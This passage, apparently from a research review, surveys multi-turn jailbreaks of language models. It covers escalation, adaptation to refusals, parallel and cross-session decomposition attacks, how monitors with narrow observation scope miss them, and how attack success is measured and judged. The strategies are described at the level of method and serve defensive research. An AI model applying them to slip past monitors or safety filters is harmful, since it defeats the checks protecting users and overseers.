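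The researchers trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless replies using the model's activations. It was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful chains and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received with it. The words of the reply stayed the same, but the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens harmful as the history grew. In most cases the biggest drop came with the first extra turn.

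They next hid the model's earlier replies from it. In some conversations the classifier then labelled more of the final reply harmful, so the earlier replies had been making it look benign. In others the change was much smaller, and the user's messages probably accounted for most of the effect. Removing the markers that show which text the assistant wrote made almost no difference, so earlier replies seem to matter for their content rather than because the model wrote them. The evidence comes from only five conversations and one style of attack, and a classifier trained on single turns may be reacting to something other than harmfulness.

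### What changes inside the model as a chain proceeds

Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that a chain succeeds because the model represents its harmful reply as benign. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three automated attack methods, using 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. From these they computed harmfulness directions much as Aziz and colleagues did, but at the end of the user's message and for conversations as well as single requests. They then measured how well the directions separated attacks from harmless conversations on a different set of goals.

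The separation improved from the early turns to the late ones and was clearest in the middle and late layers. It was best when the model received the full conversation, and removing the history or merging everything into one message generally made it worse. The researchers also computed a second direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a rough substitute for a refusal direction, and this second direction lined up only weakly with the harmfulness direction. They concluded that the attacks do not work by hiding harm from the model, because the harm signal becomes clearer over the conversation but is only loosely connected to whether the attack succeeds.

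The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged the model's replies by a standard learned from single turns, while Husieva and Alvarez judged the user's messages, partly by a standard learned from conversations. A long conversation may shift harmful text away from where single-turn examples would place it but still leave it distinct from harmless conversation. That would support mismatched generalisation, and would mean that recognising harm is only weakly linked to refusing, as it was across languages.

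The 2026 result warrants caution. The direction that gave the clearest trend came from the final turns of attacks, so we would expect it to work best near the end. Later messages may also just be more explicit, as the researchers acknowledge. Their substitute for refusal reflects the outcome of a whole conversation, and they did not test whether changing the activations would change the model's behaviour. A better test would be to strengthen the harmfulness signal late in a chain. If refusals did not return, that would be evidence against the weak-link explanation.

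*ALTSTEER* (2026) provides limited evidence on how quickly the tendency to refuse fades. An internal signal related to refusal was active for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone, and for 89.5% when a harmless question on the same topic and its answer came first. One harmless exchange therefore makes little difference, at least when the final request is still openly harmful.

### How much of the conversation matters

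If a chain works by gradually wearing down refusal, it should fail when someone cuts out its early messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on automated attacks that had already succeeded (this is Zhipeng Wei, not the Alexander Wei of *Jailbroken*). They removed the earliest user messages and ran the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model generated new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that gets about as far as the full chain:

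H_eff = min { k : ṽ_k ≥ v − ε }

Here v is the judge's score for the original chain, ṽ_k is the score with only the last k messages, and ε is the loss the researchers allow. They divided the horizon by the length of the chain, so a ratio of 1 means the chain needed its whole history.

The attacks targeted Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a different method for each model and at most five turns. For chains of three or more messages, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger run on the 70B model, it was 0.51 across 111 successful five-turn chains. The researchers call this effective-horizon compression. Two-message chains can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so their averages of 0.73 and 0.68 imply that the last message worked by itself as a single-prompt jailbreak in 54% and 64% of cases.

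These results count against the idea that refusal erodes steadily over the whole conversation. History still matters, though, because the longer chains needed about half of it on average. The results also don't favour either of the 2023 causes, since a few recent messages could create a conflict between objectives or an unfamiliar context equally well. Wei, Lee and Erichson measured only the models' outputs, not their activations. The true horizons may be somewhat longer than reported, because replies vary between tries and the method takes the shortest version that succeeds. A lucky reply can therefore make a chain look more compressible than it is. The researchers suggest repeated runs as a remedy.

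The early turns may matter mostly because they help the attacker find a message that works. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. The same could be true whenever an attacker with ten turns outperforms one with a single attempt. But search probably isn't the whole explanation, because *MultiBreak* (2026) found that messages that look benign on their own can lead to harmful replies as part of a conversation.

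Extra attempts are valuable partly because each model has its own weak points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way, but from separate pretraining runs, refuse different prompts. The general causes explain why safety fine-tuning leaves gaps, but a developer still has to test each model to find them.

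## Harmful requests spread over a conversation

Most early jailbreak research tested single prompts. In 2024 researchers turned to whole conversations, partly because filters that worked on single prompts missed attacks spread over several. That April, Microsoft explained in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* why its filters had missed a jailbreak that escalates gradually. The filters checked each prompt for harmful intent, but no prompt was a threat on its own, and searching for keywords did not help. The model was also unlikely to refuse, because each request went only slightly beyond what it had already written.

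Microsoft then gave its existing detectors the earlier conversation along with the newest message. This change alone made the attack significantly less effective, though Microsoft's post gives no figure. By August 2026, Li and colleagues had found 45 published methods for multi-turn jailbreaks.

### Very long inputs

At the start of 2023 a typical model accepted about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and by April 2024 some accepted a million or more. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that very long inputs can weaken a model's refusals.

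Limiting input length would prevent these attacks entirely, but Anthropic wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs. Fine-tuning the model to refuse the attacks made it hold out for longer inputs, but it still failed eventually. This may be because the weakness grows with input length in the same statistical pattern as in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to pick up a task from material in its input. Training that removed the weakness completely might damage that ability too.

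Anthropic had more success with classifying and modifying the input before it reached the model. In one case this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, though the company was still studying how such methods affected the model's usefulness. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested fine-tuning and input sanitisation, which cleans up the input before the model reads it, separately and together. Each gave an incremental improvement.

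A filter that checks messages one at a time has all the evidence it needs when an attack arrives in a single message, but not when the attack is spread over a chain of messages.

### Four kinds of chain

Li and colleagues classified the 45 methods by how the attacker arranges the harmful goal over the interaction, rather than by the wording of the prompts. They argue that this arrangement determines how much a defender must observe to notice the attack.

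| Kind of chain | What the attacker does | What the defender must see |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | The attacker uses earlier turns to make a later harmful request look reasonable. | The session |
| Adaptation to refusals | The attacker keeps the same goal and changes approach as the model responds. | A turn in some cases, the session in others |
| Parallel attempts | The attacker pursues one goal along several related conversations and uses what each one reveals. | Linked sessions |
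| Division among sessions | The attacker splits the goal into harmless-looking parts, requests them in separate sessions and combines the answers. | Linked sessions |

The evidence of gradual escalation is in how the turns relate to each other, so a safeguard that checks each message separately cannot detect it. An attacker who adapts to refusals is easier to notice, because the goal usually stays the same and a single message may reveal it. If no message does, the defender has to look at how the attempts change over the session.

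When an attacker tries several prompts in parallel, each conversation may look ordinary, and the search for one that works becomes visible only when someone compares the conversations. These conversations may branch from a shared beginning rather than start as separate sessions. When an attacker divides a task among sessions, no single session contains the harmful goal, and the attacker combines the answers somewhere the service cannot observe.

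The four kinds overlap, and the scope needed for a chain that combines them depends on the combination. Two reviewers independently classified the 45 methods, agreed on 40, and settled the other five by discussion. The evidence is weaker for the two kinds that need linked sessions. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on escalation and adaptation, because they found no implementations of the other two that suited controlled tests. They therefore infer from how those attacks work that defenders must link sessions. The inference is convincing, and it holds whether or not chains succeed more often than repeated single tries, which researchers dispute.

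A safeguard with a narrower scope than the table lists can still stop some chains, because an attacker may send one message that is suspicious enough to block by itself. The scopes in the table are best understood as what a defender needs to recognise the whole pattern. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence for conversations, also applied single-prompt safeguards separately at each turn. They caught some parallel attempts but missed escalation across turns.

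### A quiz with eight answers

A harmless example makes the role of observation scope easier to follow. Suppose a quiz assistant must not reveal which of eight answers is right, but may reply to yes-or-no questions about it. A well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining candidates, so after n replies there are

8 / 2^n

candidates left. That makes four after one reply, two after two and one after three.

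Suppose the assistant checks each reply separately and blocks any that would identify the answer. By itself, each of the three replies only narrows eight candidates to four, so the assistant allows them all. Together they leave one candidate, and the user learns the answer. Judging individual replies more accurately would not help, because the assistant already judged each one correctly.

The assistant could instead count the candidates that remain over the session. Let C_t be the set of answers still possible after t replies, and let A_t be the set of answers consistent with reply t alone. Then

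C_t = C_{t−1} ∩ A_t

and the rule requires C_t to contain at least two answers. It allows the first two replies and stops the third. It has to refuse a question if either possible reply would leave one candidate, because a refusal that depended on the true answer would give that answer away.

One person could ask the three questions from three accounts. Each session would still have four candidates, so the session rule would allow every reply, and the person could pick out the one candidate that fits all three replies. To prevent this, the assistant would have to count candidates across the accounts.

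A person with three accounts can split a harmful request into three questions and ask one from each account. Three strangers might also ask those questions, one each, without any of them learning the full answer, and the assistant would receive the same messages. If it counted across accounts, it would refuse the third stranger for no good reason, and if it didn't, it would miss the person with three accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that if a service cannot link an attacker's identities and the attacker can keep trying, it cannot use the requests alone to reliably stop divided tasks while rarely blocking harmless ones. Stronger identity checks can make accounts easier to link, but they reduce access and privacy.

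The quiz is simpler than real misuse because the assistant knows exactly what it must protect and can count the candidates. A chat service has no complete list of harmful goals, so its safeguards have to estimate from the text how close a user is to reaching one.

### How much a wider view helps

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of linking one user's sessions. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided tasks. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.89 for jailbreak prompts and 0.76 for the pieces.

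The researchers then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. For each user, they stored up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent, because a long run of harmless messages cannot push the suspicious ones out. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 on single requests to 0.86 on user histories. The trained version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that seeing more requests together helps most when the model can reason about them. But false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

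Within a single session, some defences reason over the accumulated dialogue, some carry a compact record from turn to turn, and some add up evidence of risk (Wei and colleagues, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*). *TRACE* (2026), which trains a defence to reason about the whole dialogue, achieved the lowest attack success rate against six of seven multi-turn attack methods while still answering harmless requests on tests of over-refusal. But *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor that rechecked the accumulated conversation after every turn still missed most successful jailbreaks, so checking the whole conversation is not enough if the monitor scores it badly.

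Li and colleagues point out that a monitor with a wide scope can update its risk estimate at each turn, without waiting for the conversation to end. They recommend that evaluations report the monitor's observation scope and the earliest point at which the harmful goal is identifiable.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put a similar idea into practice for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including 582 in which a user divides a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests within one conversation. For each harmful transcript they defined a harm window:

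W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and O_exec is the point at which it carries out the overall goal. A warning before E interrupts an agent that has done nothing harmful yet, and one after O_exec comes too late to prevent the harm. If t* is the position of the monitor's first warning, a good monitor should maximise

P(t* ∈ W | harmful transcript)

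while raising a warning on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. On the usual measure, which ignores timing, their monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on divided tasks. But every monitor did poorly at giving its first warning within the window, even though the window for these tasks was typically ten messages long. A high detection score over whole transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would have prevented the harm. The 10% limit is also generous for a public service, where nearly all traffic is harmless. A language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real agents may behave differently.

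### The cost in money and privacy

An obvious objection is that wider observation costs more and intrudes on users. The computing cost can grow quickly even within a session. If each turn adds L tokens, a filter that reads only the newest turn processes nL tokens over n turns. A filter that rereads the whole conversation each time processes

L(1 + 2 + … + n) = L · n(n + 1) / 2

Over 20 turns that is 210L instead of 20L, more than ten times as much, unless the filter can reuse its earlier computation.

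Defences can avoid much of this overhead by storing only part of the history or a compressed form of it. The user-level monitor that Brown and colleagues tested needs only a short list of past requests and one extra model call per new request. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models called encoders, which turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoders can run while the main model is still processing the request, so they add almost no delay.

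Privacy is a harder problem, mainly for safeguards that compare sessions. A safeguard that covers one session needs only the text that the software already passes to the model at every turn. To compare sessions, someone has to store the conversations and work out which ones belong together.

Anthropic keeps data from its strongest models for at least 30 days, partly because, according to its *Covered Models* policy, some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Many business customers had relied on zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's replies. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies generally understood the reason for the new policy, but many found it difficult to accept, especially in regulated industries. Willing (2026), in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, reported scrutiny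 of both the retained data and the near-total lack of identity checks around frontier models. The two issues are related because stored conversations are less useful for finding harmful tasks split across accounts if the company cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person.

Both leading companies responded by proposing to separate automated monitoring from human access. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. In a version under development, the content stays on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted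 this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

In September, Anthropic announced a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. The service is free, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfer. Until the option is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their traffic, but the company is less able to compare their requests over time.

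These designs answer the objection that a provider's employees could read confidential material. They do less for anyone who objects to automated analysis across sessions, because the designs are meant to do that analysis. Leaving review to customers also makes more sense when the customer is the victim, for example of stolen login details, than when the customer is misusing the model. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate, so it is unclear how well the systems find divided tasks.

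Services can also link requests without learning who sent them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to send a hashed identifier for each user, which is a scrambled version of a username or email address that stays the same across requests. These identifiers are optional, and a person with several accounts would normally have a different one for each.

*TwinGate* links requests by meaning, without using identifiers. One encoder is trained to place the parts of the same harmful goal close together, even when they share few words. A second encoder, without this training, checks that the system has not linked harmless requests merely because their topics are related. On harmful goals absent from its training data, the system found more than 76% while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That is a strong result, but it would still allow up to 2,000 false alarms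 a day on a service with a million harmless requests daily. The system also needs a searchable record of earlier requests from all users, so it must store information about what people asked even though it doesn't need to identify them. Nor can it use meaning to distinguish the three strangers in the quiz from one person with three accounts, because their questions are the same.

Account-based monitoring remains useful despite this gap, because using many accounts takes effort and may look unusual. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to obtain by strengthening identity or payment checks. Stricter checks would make an attacker's requests easier to link, but would also exclude some legitimate users who cannot or do not want to identify themselves.

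## How jailbreak success is measured

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's attack success rate, the share of harmful test goals for which a judge decides that the safeguards failed. The judge may be a person, another language model or a program that searches for refusal phrases. The rate depends on the goals, the judge, the tested model's settings and the number of attempts allowed. Papers differ on all of these, so two rates for the same model are often not comparable.

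### The number of tries

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of the attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR = (1/n) × Σ_i 1[ J(q_i, y_it) = 1 for some t ≤ K ]

Here q_i is one of n goals, y_it is the model's reply on try t, K is the maximum number of tries, and J is the judge's verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure). The term in the sum equals 1 if any try succeeded, so the rate is the share of goals rather than of replies that succeeded. A model that refuses 99 times and answers once counts as jailbroken on that goal.

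If each independent try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time, even though the model's safeguards are the same for 50 attempts as for one.

The formula applies to one goal at a time, so using an average p for a whole test set can mislead. Suppose half the goals succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2%, but 50 tries per goal would give an attack success rate of about 44%, because only the first half can ever succeed. The formula also assumes that tries don't affect each other, which is reasonable for separate new conversations but doubtful within one session, where the model's earlier refusals stay in the history.

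The number of tries makes a large difference to the measured success rate. *MT-JailBench* compared five automated multi-turn methods on 159 harmful goals, first with up to 50 exchanges each and then with at most 10 and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rates of three methods fell by 20 to 35 percentage points under the tighter limit, while the other two changed by less than 6. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of tries for two methods, one went from leading the other by 32 points to trailing it by 50. They recommend asking the same questions without a jailbreak, with as many tries as the attack gets, to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of asking more often.

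### How judges err

Many early studies counted any reply without a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that this greatly exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked. They tried to reproduce a published result in which translating questions into Scots Gaelic had jailbroken GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of GPT-4's replies were too empty or incoherent to be of use to an attacker.

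Their remedy was a judge that also considers how useful the reply is. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply with no useful content.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating as correct. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's moderation classifier understated it by 0.16, and the new judge was within about 0.01. HarmBench, a classifier released around the same time, did almost as well. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so accuracy on them is weak evidence that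 a judge can recognise a correct answer on advanced biology.

Newer results show that the measured success rate still depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models, with 50 goals each. The average success rate was 68.3% when judged by refusal phrases, 20.0% by a trained classifier and 26.8% by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. For translation into languages with little web text, the rate was 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by the language model. When they read the 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

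Neither of the more careful judges was consistently stricter. The classifier found no successes for a method based on fiction, while the language model counted 56 out of 150. Without human labels for those replies, it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The original tests of StrongREJECT don't show this either, because Nguyen and colleagues used a different model as the judge.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and an attacker makes 100 independent tries per goal, the judge will report at least one success for about 63% of goals even if every reply is harmless. A judge that looks accurate on single replies can therefore be nearly useless when each goal gets many tries.

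One precaution is to require several judges to agree. When *MT-JailBench* counted only successes that three judges confirmed, one method's rate against GPT-5 fell from 81% to 21% and another's from 24% to 19%. The larger drop suggests that a lenient judge produced much of that method's apparent advantage. But requiring agreement can only lower a rate, so the stricter figure is not necessarily correct.

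### Scoring a whole conversation

A judge has more to decide in a conversation, because some replies may be partly harmful and the harm may build up over several turns. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measured how well judges agree in this setting. An attacker model had up to ten rounds to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. The same three models then acted as judges, scoring every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). A median score of 4 or more counted as a jailbreak.

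Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges scored each of those at least 4. The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or polite, which does not affect the success rate. They also differed in how often they gave a 3, the score for general information that nobody could act on directly. This second disagreement matters more for chains, where an attacker may collect partial answers.

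The judges' agreement does not show that they were accurate, since the study had no human labels and the judges may make the same mistakes. They also read only the latest reply, so they could miss harmful information that the model had spread across several replies. Judges, like safeguards, need to see enough of the conversation to catch this.

The attacker model was another source of error. It refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini, so Gemini may be less safe than it looked. In longer trial runs, the attacker gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley stresses that the sample is too small for general conclusions. With 4 successes in 15, a standard 95% confidence interval for the jailbreak rate runs from roughly 11% to 52%. Three of the four successes came in the first round, so the study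 provides little evidence about chains that succeed late.

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English. The conversations cover 22 everyday and specialist settings and six areas of harm, including privacy, aggression and illegality. People wrote the user's side of each conversation using one of seven kinds of attack, and one of three chat models replied.

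The benchmark's main addition is to score three abilities separately: identifying the risk, handling it safely and keeping to a safe position under pressure. A judge model rates every turn from 1 to 10 on each ability, and the lowest-scoring turn sets the score for the whole conversation, because one harmful reply can undo any number of safe ones. Longer conversations therefore tend to score worse, even if their turns are just as safe on average, because they contain more chances for a low score.

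Separate scores can reveal a weakness that a single success rate would not show. In the aggression category, for example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 7.87 for handling unsafe content but only 6.93 for identifying it. The benchmark also reports an attack success rate, which counts scores below 7 as successful attacks. In both languages, every model's average for identifying aggression was between 6.64 and 6.96, just under 7, so a judge that scored slightly higher could lower the success rates considerably. Five experts checked 100 conversations and agreed with the judge model more than 80% of the time, which is good but leaves room for such shifts.

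Cao and colleagues gave every model the same prewritten history at each turn, which makes the test repeatable and the comparison fair. But the earlier replies come from other models, and the user's next message does not respond to the tested model's last reply. The benchmark measures how a model continues a difficult conversation, and probably understates what an attacker who adapts to the model's replies could achieve.

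### The loss of ability

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a forbidden question but also make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues separated the model's willingness to answer from its ability in two ways. They tried 37 jailbreak methods on a model without safety fine-tuning, which would have answered anyway, and then used the methods on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. In both experiments, the methods that had overcome the most refusals in other tests tended to produce worse answers.

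Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, removed the need for a judge's opinion by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions, through either a system prompt or further training, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they instead reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which set off the model's own refusals. They define the jailbreak tax as

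(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" means the accuracy of the original model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only the questions the jailbroken model answered. A tax of zero means that the jailbreak restored the model's full ability.

The largest jailbreak tax, or loss of ability after a jailbreak, was 92%, on mathematics. Some methods had almost no tax, which shows that the added refusals had not damaged the models' knowledge. The tax did not consistently fall with model size or rise with problem difficulty. On the reworded problems, Claude's accuracy fell by up to 26%. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a method succeeded and how large its tax was. Nikolić and colleagues tested only eight methods, so the two results may not conflict.

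Anthropic tested its own Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The model scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. By the formula above, the taxes are 56% and 34%. These figures understate the loss, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

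These losses make many jailbreaks less dangerous than their success rates suggest, especially for work that needs long and accurate reasoning, but they are not a dependable safeguard. An attacker can choose a method that causes little loss, and Cunningham and colleagues expect new attacks to preserve more of the model's ability. A very capable model may also remain useful after losing a third of its accuracy. Measuring the loss on harmful tasks directly would help, but it requires a version of the model without safety training, which developers rarely share.

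### Repetition or organisation

Researchers disagree about whether multi-turn jailbreaks succeed because of how the conversation develops or because the attacker gets more tries. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) likens them to repeating a single-prompt attack. Li and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that an attack's organisation contributes much more to its success than repetition, which adds little.

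In the paper's main test, the attacker made the same harmful requests in three ways: asking once, repeating the request with small changes after each refusal, or leading up to it over a conversation of similar length. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows the success rate that two independent tries would achieve if every goal had the success rate in the first column.

| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Organised chain | Two independent tries (calculated) |
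|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 10% |

The organised chain did far better than repetition on all four models. But repetition did worse than even two independent tries would have, so the repeated requests were not independent tries with equal chances. Some goals may be nearly impossible with any number of tries. The earlier refusals also stayed in the conversation and may have made the next refusal more likely. The test therefore shows that persisting within one conversation is a poor strategy, but it is weaker evidence about starting many new conversations.

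A second experiment, on seven mostly smaller models, compared a deliberately ordered conversation with a repetitive one of the same length and with one in random order. The ordered version did best or tied for best on every model, but the repetitive version matched it on two and came within 10 points on three more. The gap was large only on Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, at 36 and 24 points. Ordering the conversation seems to help most against models that resist repetition.

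The best evidence that repetition matters comes from tests with many more tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests, unchanged and without any jailbreak, 100 times each. On a single try, none of their three judges found a success. After 100 tries, the judge using StrongREJECT's instructions found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. If all the requests were equally easy, a success probability of 0.7% per try would produce the 50% result. At least one of five tries would then succeed about 3% of the time, so a short test would show little effect from repetition.

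*MT-JailBench* partly supports both sides. Repeating a single conversational strategy eventually worked about as well as using a different planned strategy for each run, which suggests that much of the success comes from random variation. But each run was a whole conversation, and changing how the method wrote its messages affected success more than changing its other parts.

Organising prompts into a chain probably adds something beyond extra tries, at least against the models that Li and colleagues tested. It is unclear how much, because the experiments used different models and numbers of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model far smaller than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. A fair comparison would allow the same number of model replies for an organised chain and a repeated single prompt, start a new conversation for each repeat, and use the same judge to score both. If repetition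 explains most of the success, developers could help a great deal by limiting repeated attempts, whereas organised chains call for safeguards that track the conversation.

### Time, queries and cost

A well-defended model can have an attack success rate close to zero, which is little guide to how long the defence would hold against a determined attacker. Anthropic therefore measures how hard it is for its testers to find a serious weakness. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants look for one method that works on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

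The first measure is the number of hours a tester needs to find a jailbreak. It is easy to understand and close to what a defender wants to know, but testers report their own hours and differ greatly in skill. An average over successful testers also leaves out everyone who gave up, so it can make a system look easier to break than it is.

The second measure divides the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries that all testers sent, including those who found nothing. It can be used to compare systems that received different amounts of testing. The rate still depends on how people test, since thousands of nearly identical automated queries would lower it without making the system any safer. The counts are also small. One system's rate of 0.009 per thousand queries came from two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.032. The two measures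 can also give different results. Another Anthropic system had almost the same rate, but its testers needed less time on average to find a vulnerability.

Cost to the attacker is harder to measure but more informative. If each independent try costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is

c / p

Cutting p, the chance that a single try succeeds, from 2% to 1% doubles the expected number of tries from 50 to 100, although it looks like a small improvement in a table of success rates. A full account of the attacker's effort would also include their time, the computing cost of any helper models and the price of replacing banned accounts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reporting success at several budgets to distinguish methods that work at once from those that need a long search. All of these measures apply to the first person to find a jailbreak. Once that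 person publishes a reusable method, later attackers need to do almost no searching until the developer patches it.

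## Training models to stay safe over many turns

By mid-2024, several research groups had defences that stopped nearly every automated jailbreak on the standard tests, which sent one prompt and scored one reply. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, tested the same kind of defences against people using a chat interface and published the results that August in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*.

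The researchers tested four defences, all on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with no filters around the model. Two, circuit breakers and a closed commercial model called Cygnet, interfere with the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to stay safe while researchers disturb its activations. DeRTa teaches it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

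Up to three experienced red-teamers had 30 minutes each to attempt each of 240 harmful goals. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then a GPT-4o judge confirmed it. The researchers also ran six automated single-turn methods and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded. Even so, the human success rate against the three open defences was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the automated rate. People succeeded on 70.4% of goals against Cygnet, whose developers had reported rates of zero under the usual automated attacks. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers alone, but people broke it more often, so the automated scores ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

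The 70% figure is for skilled attackers who had more than one chance, not typical users. About 92% of the successful attempts took more than one turn, and they lasted 13 to 17 minutes on average, which is little effort for someone determined to get the answer.

### Safety examples written as whole conversations

Most safety training examples were single requests, so an obvious fix was to train on conversations. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) proposed applying the two usual training stages, imitation of example replies and reinforcement learning, to multi-turn dialogues. It also anticipated that this could conflict with other training, which teaches the model to keep following instructions from turn to turn.

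In the simplest version, the developer collects or generates conversations that lead towards harm, writes the reply the model should have given, and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. In another, the developer pairs a better and a worse reply to the same conversation history and trains the model to prefer the better one. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which reviews these methods, concludes that they improve overall resistance but are imprecise about individual turns. A model may miss risk that builds up in the middle of a conversation, or respond to possible risk with such broad caution that it becomes less helpful.

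*TRACE* deals with this partly by making one training example for every user turn, containing the conversation up to that point. The model therefore trains on the same conversation both while it is still harmless and after it has become dangerous, and it learns to choose each time between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to monitor conversations and found that the choice of labels makes a large difference. With one label for each whole conversation, the model missed 8.9% of harmful conversations and blocked 39.1% of harmless ones. With a label for each turn, it missed 73.8% and blocked 7.0%. Whole-conversation labels probably teach the model to block innocent openings, because they mark the innocent opening of an attack as harmful. Turn labels avoid that mistake, but they make harmful examples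 so rare in the data that the model learns to let nearly everything pass. Giving some examples more weight in training cut the misses from 73.8% to 37.9%, which fits this explanation.

Developers can also use conversation data without changing the main model. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate moderator on human-annotated conversations to detect hidden intent and warn the main model. The moderator cut the attack success rate by 51.2% and left the main model's abilities about the same. The drawback is that developers must run and maintain a second model.

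### Circuit breakers

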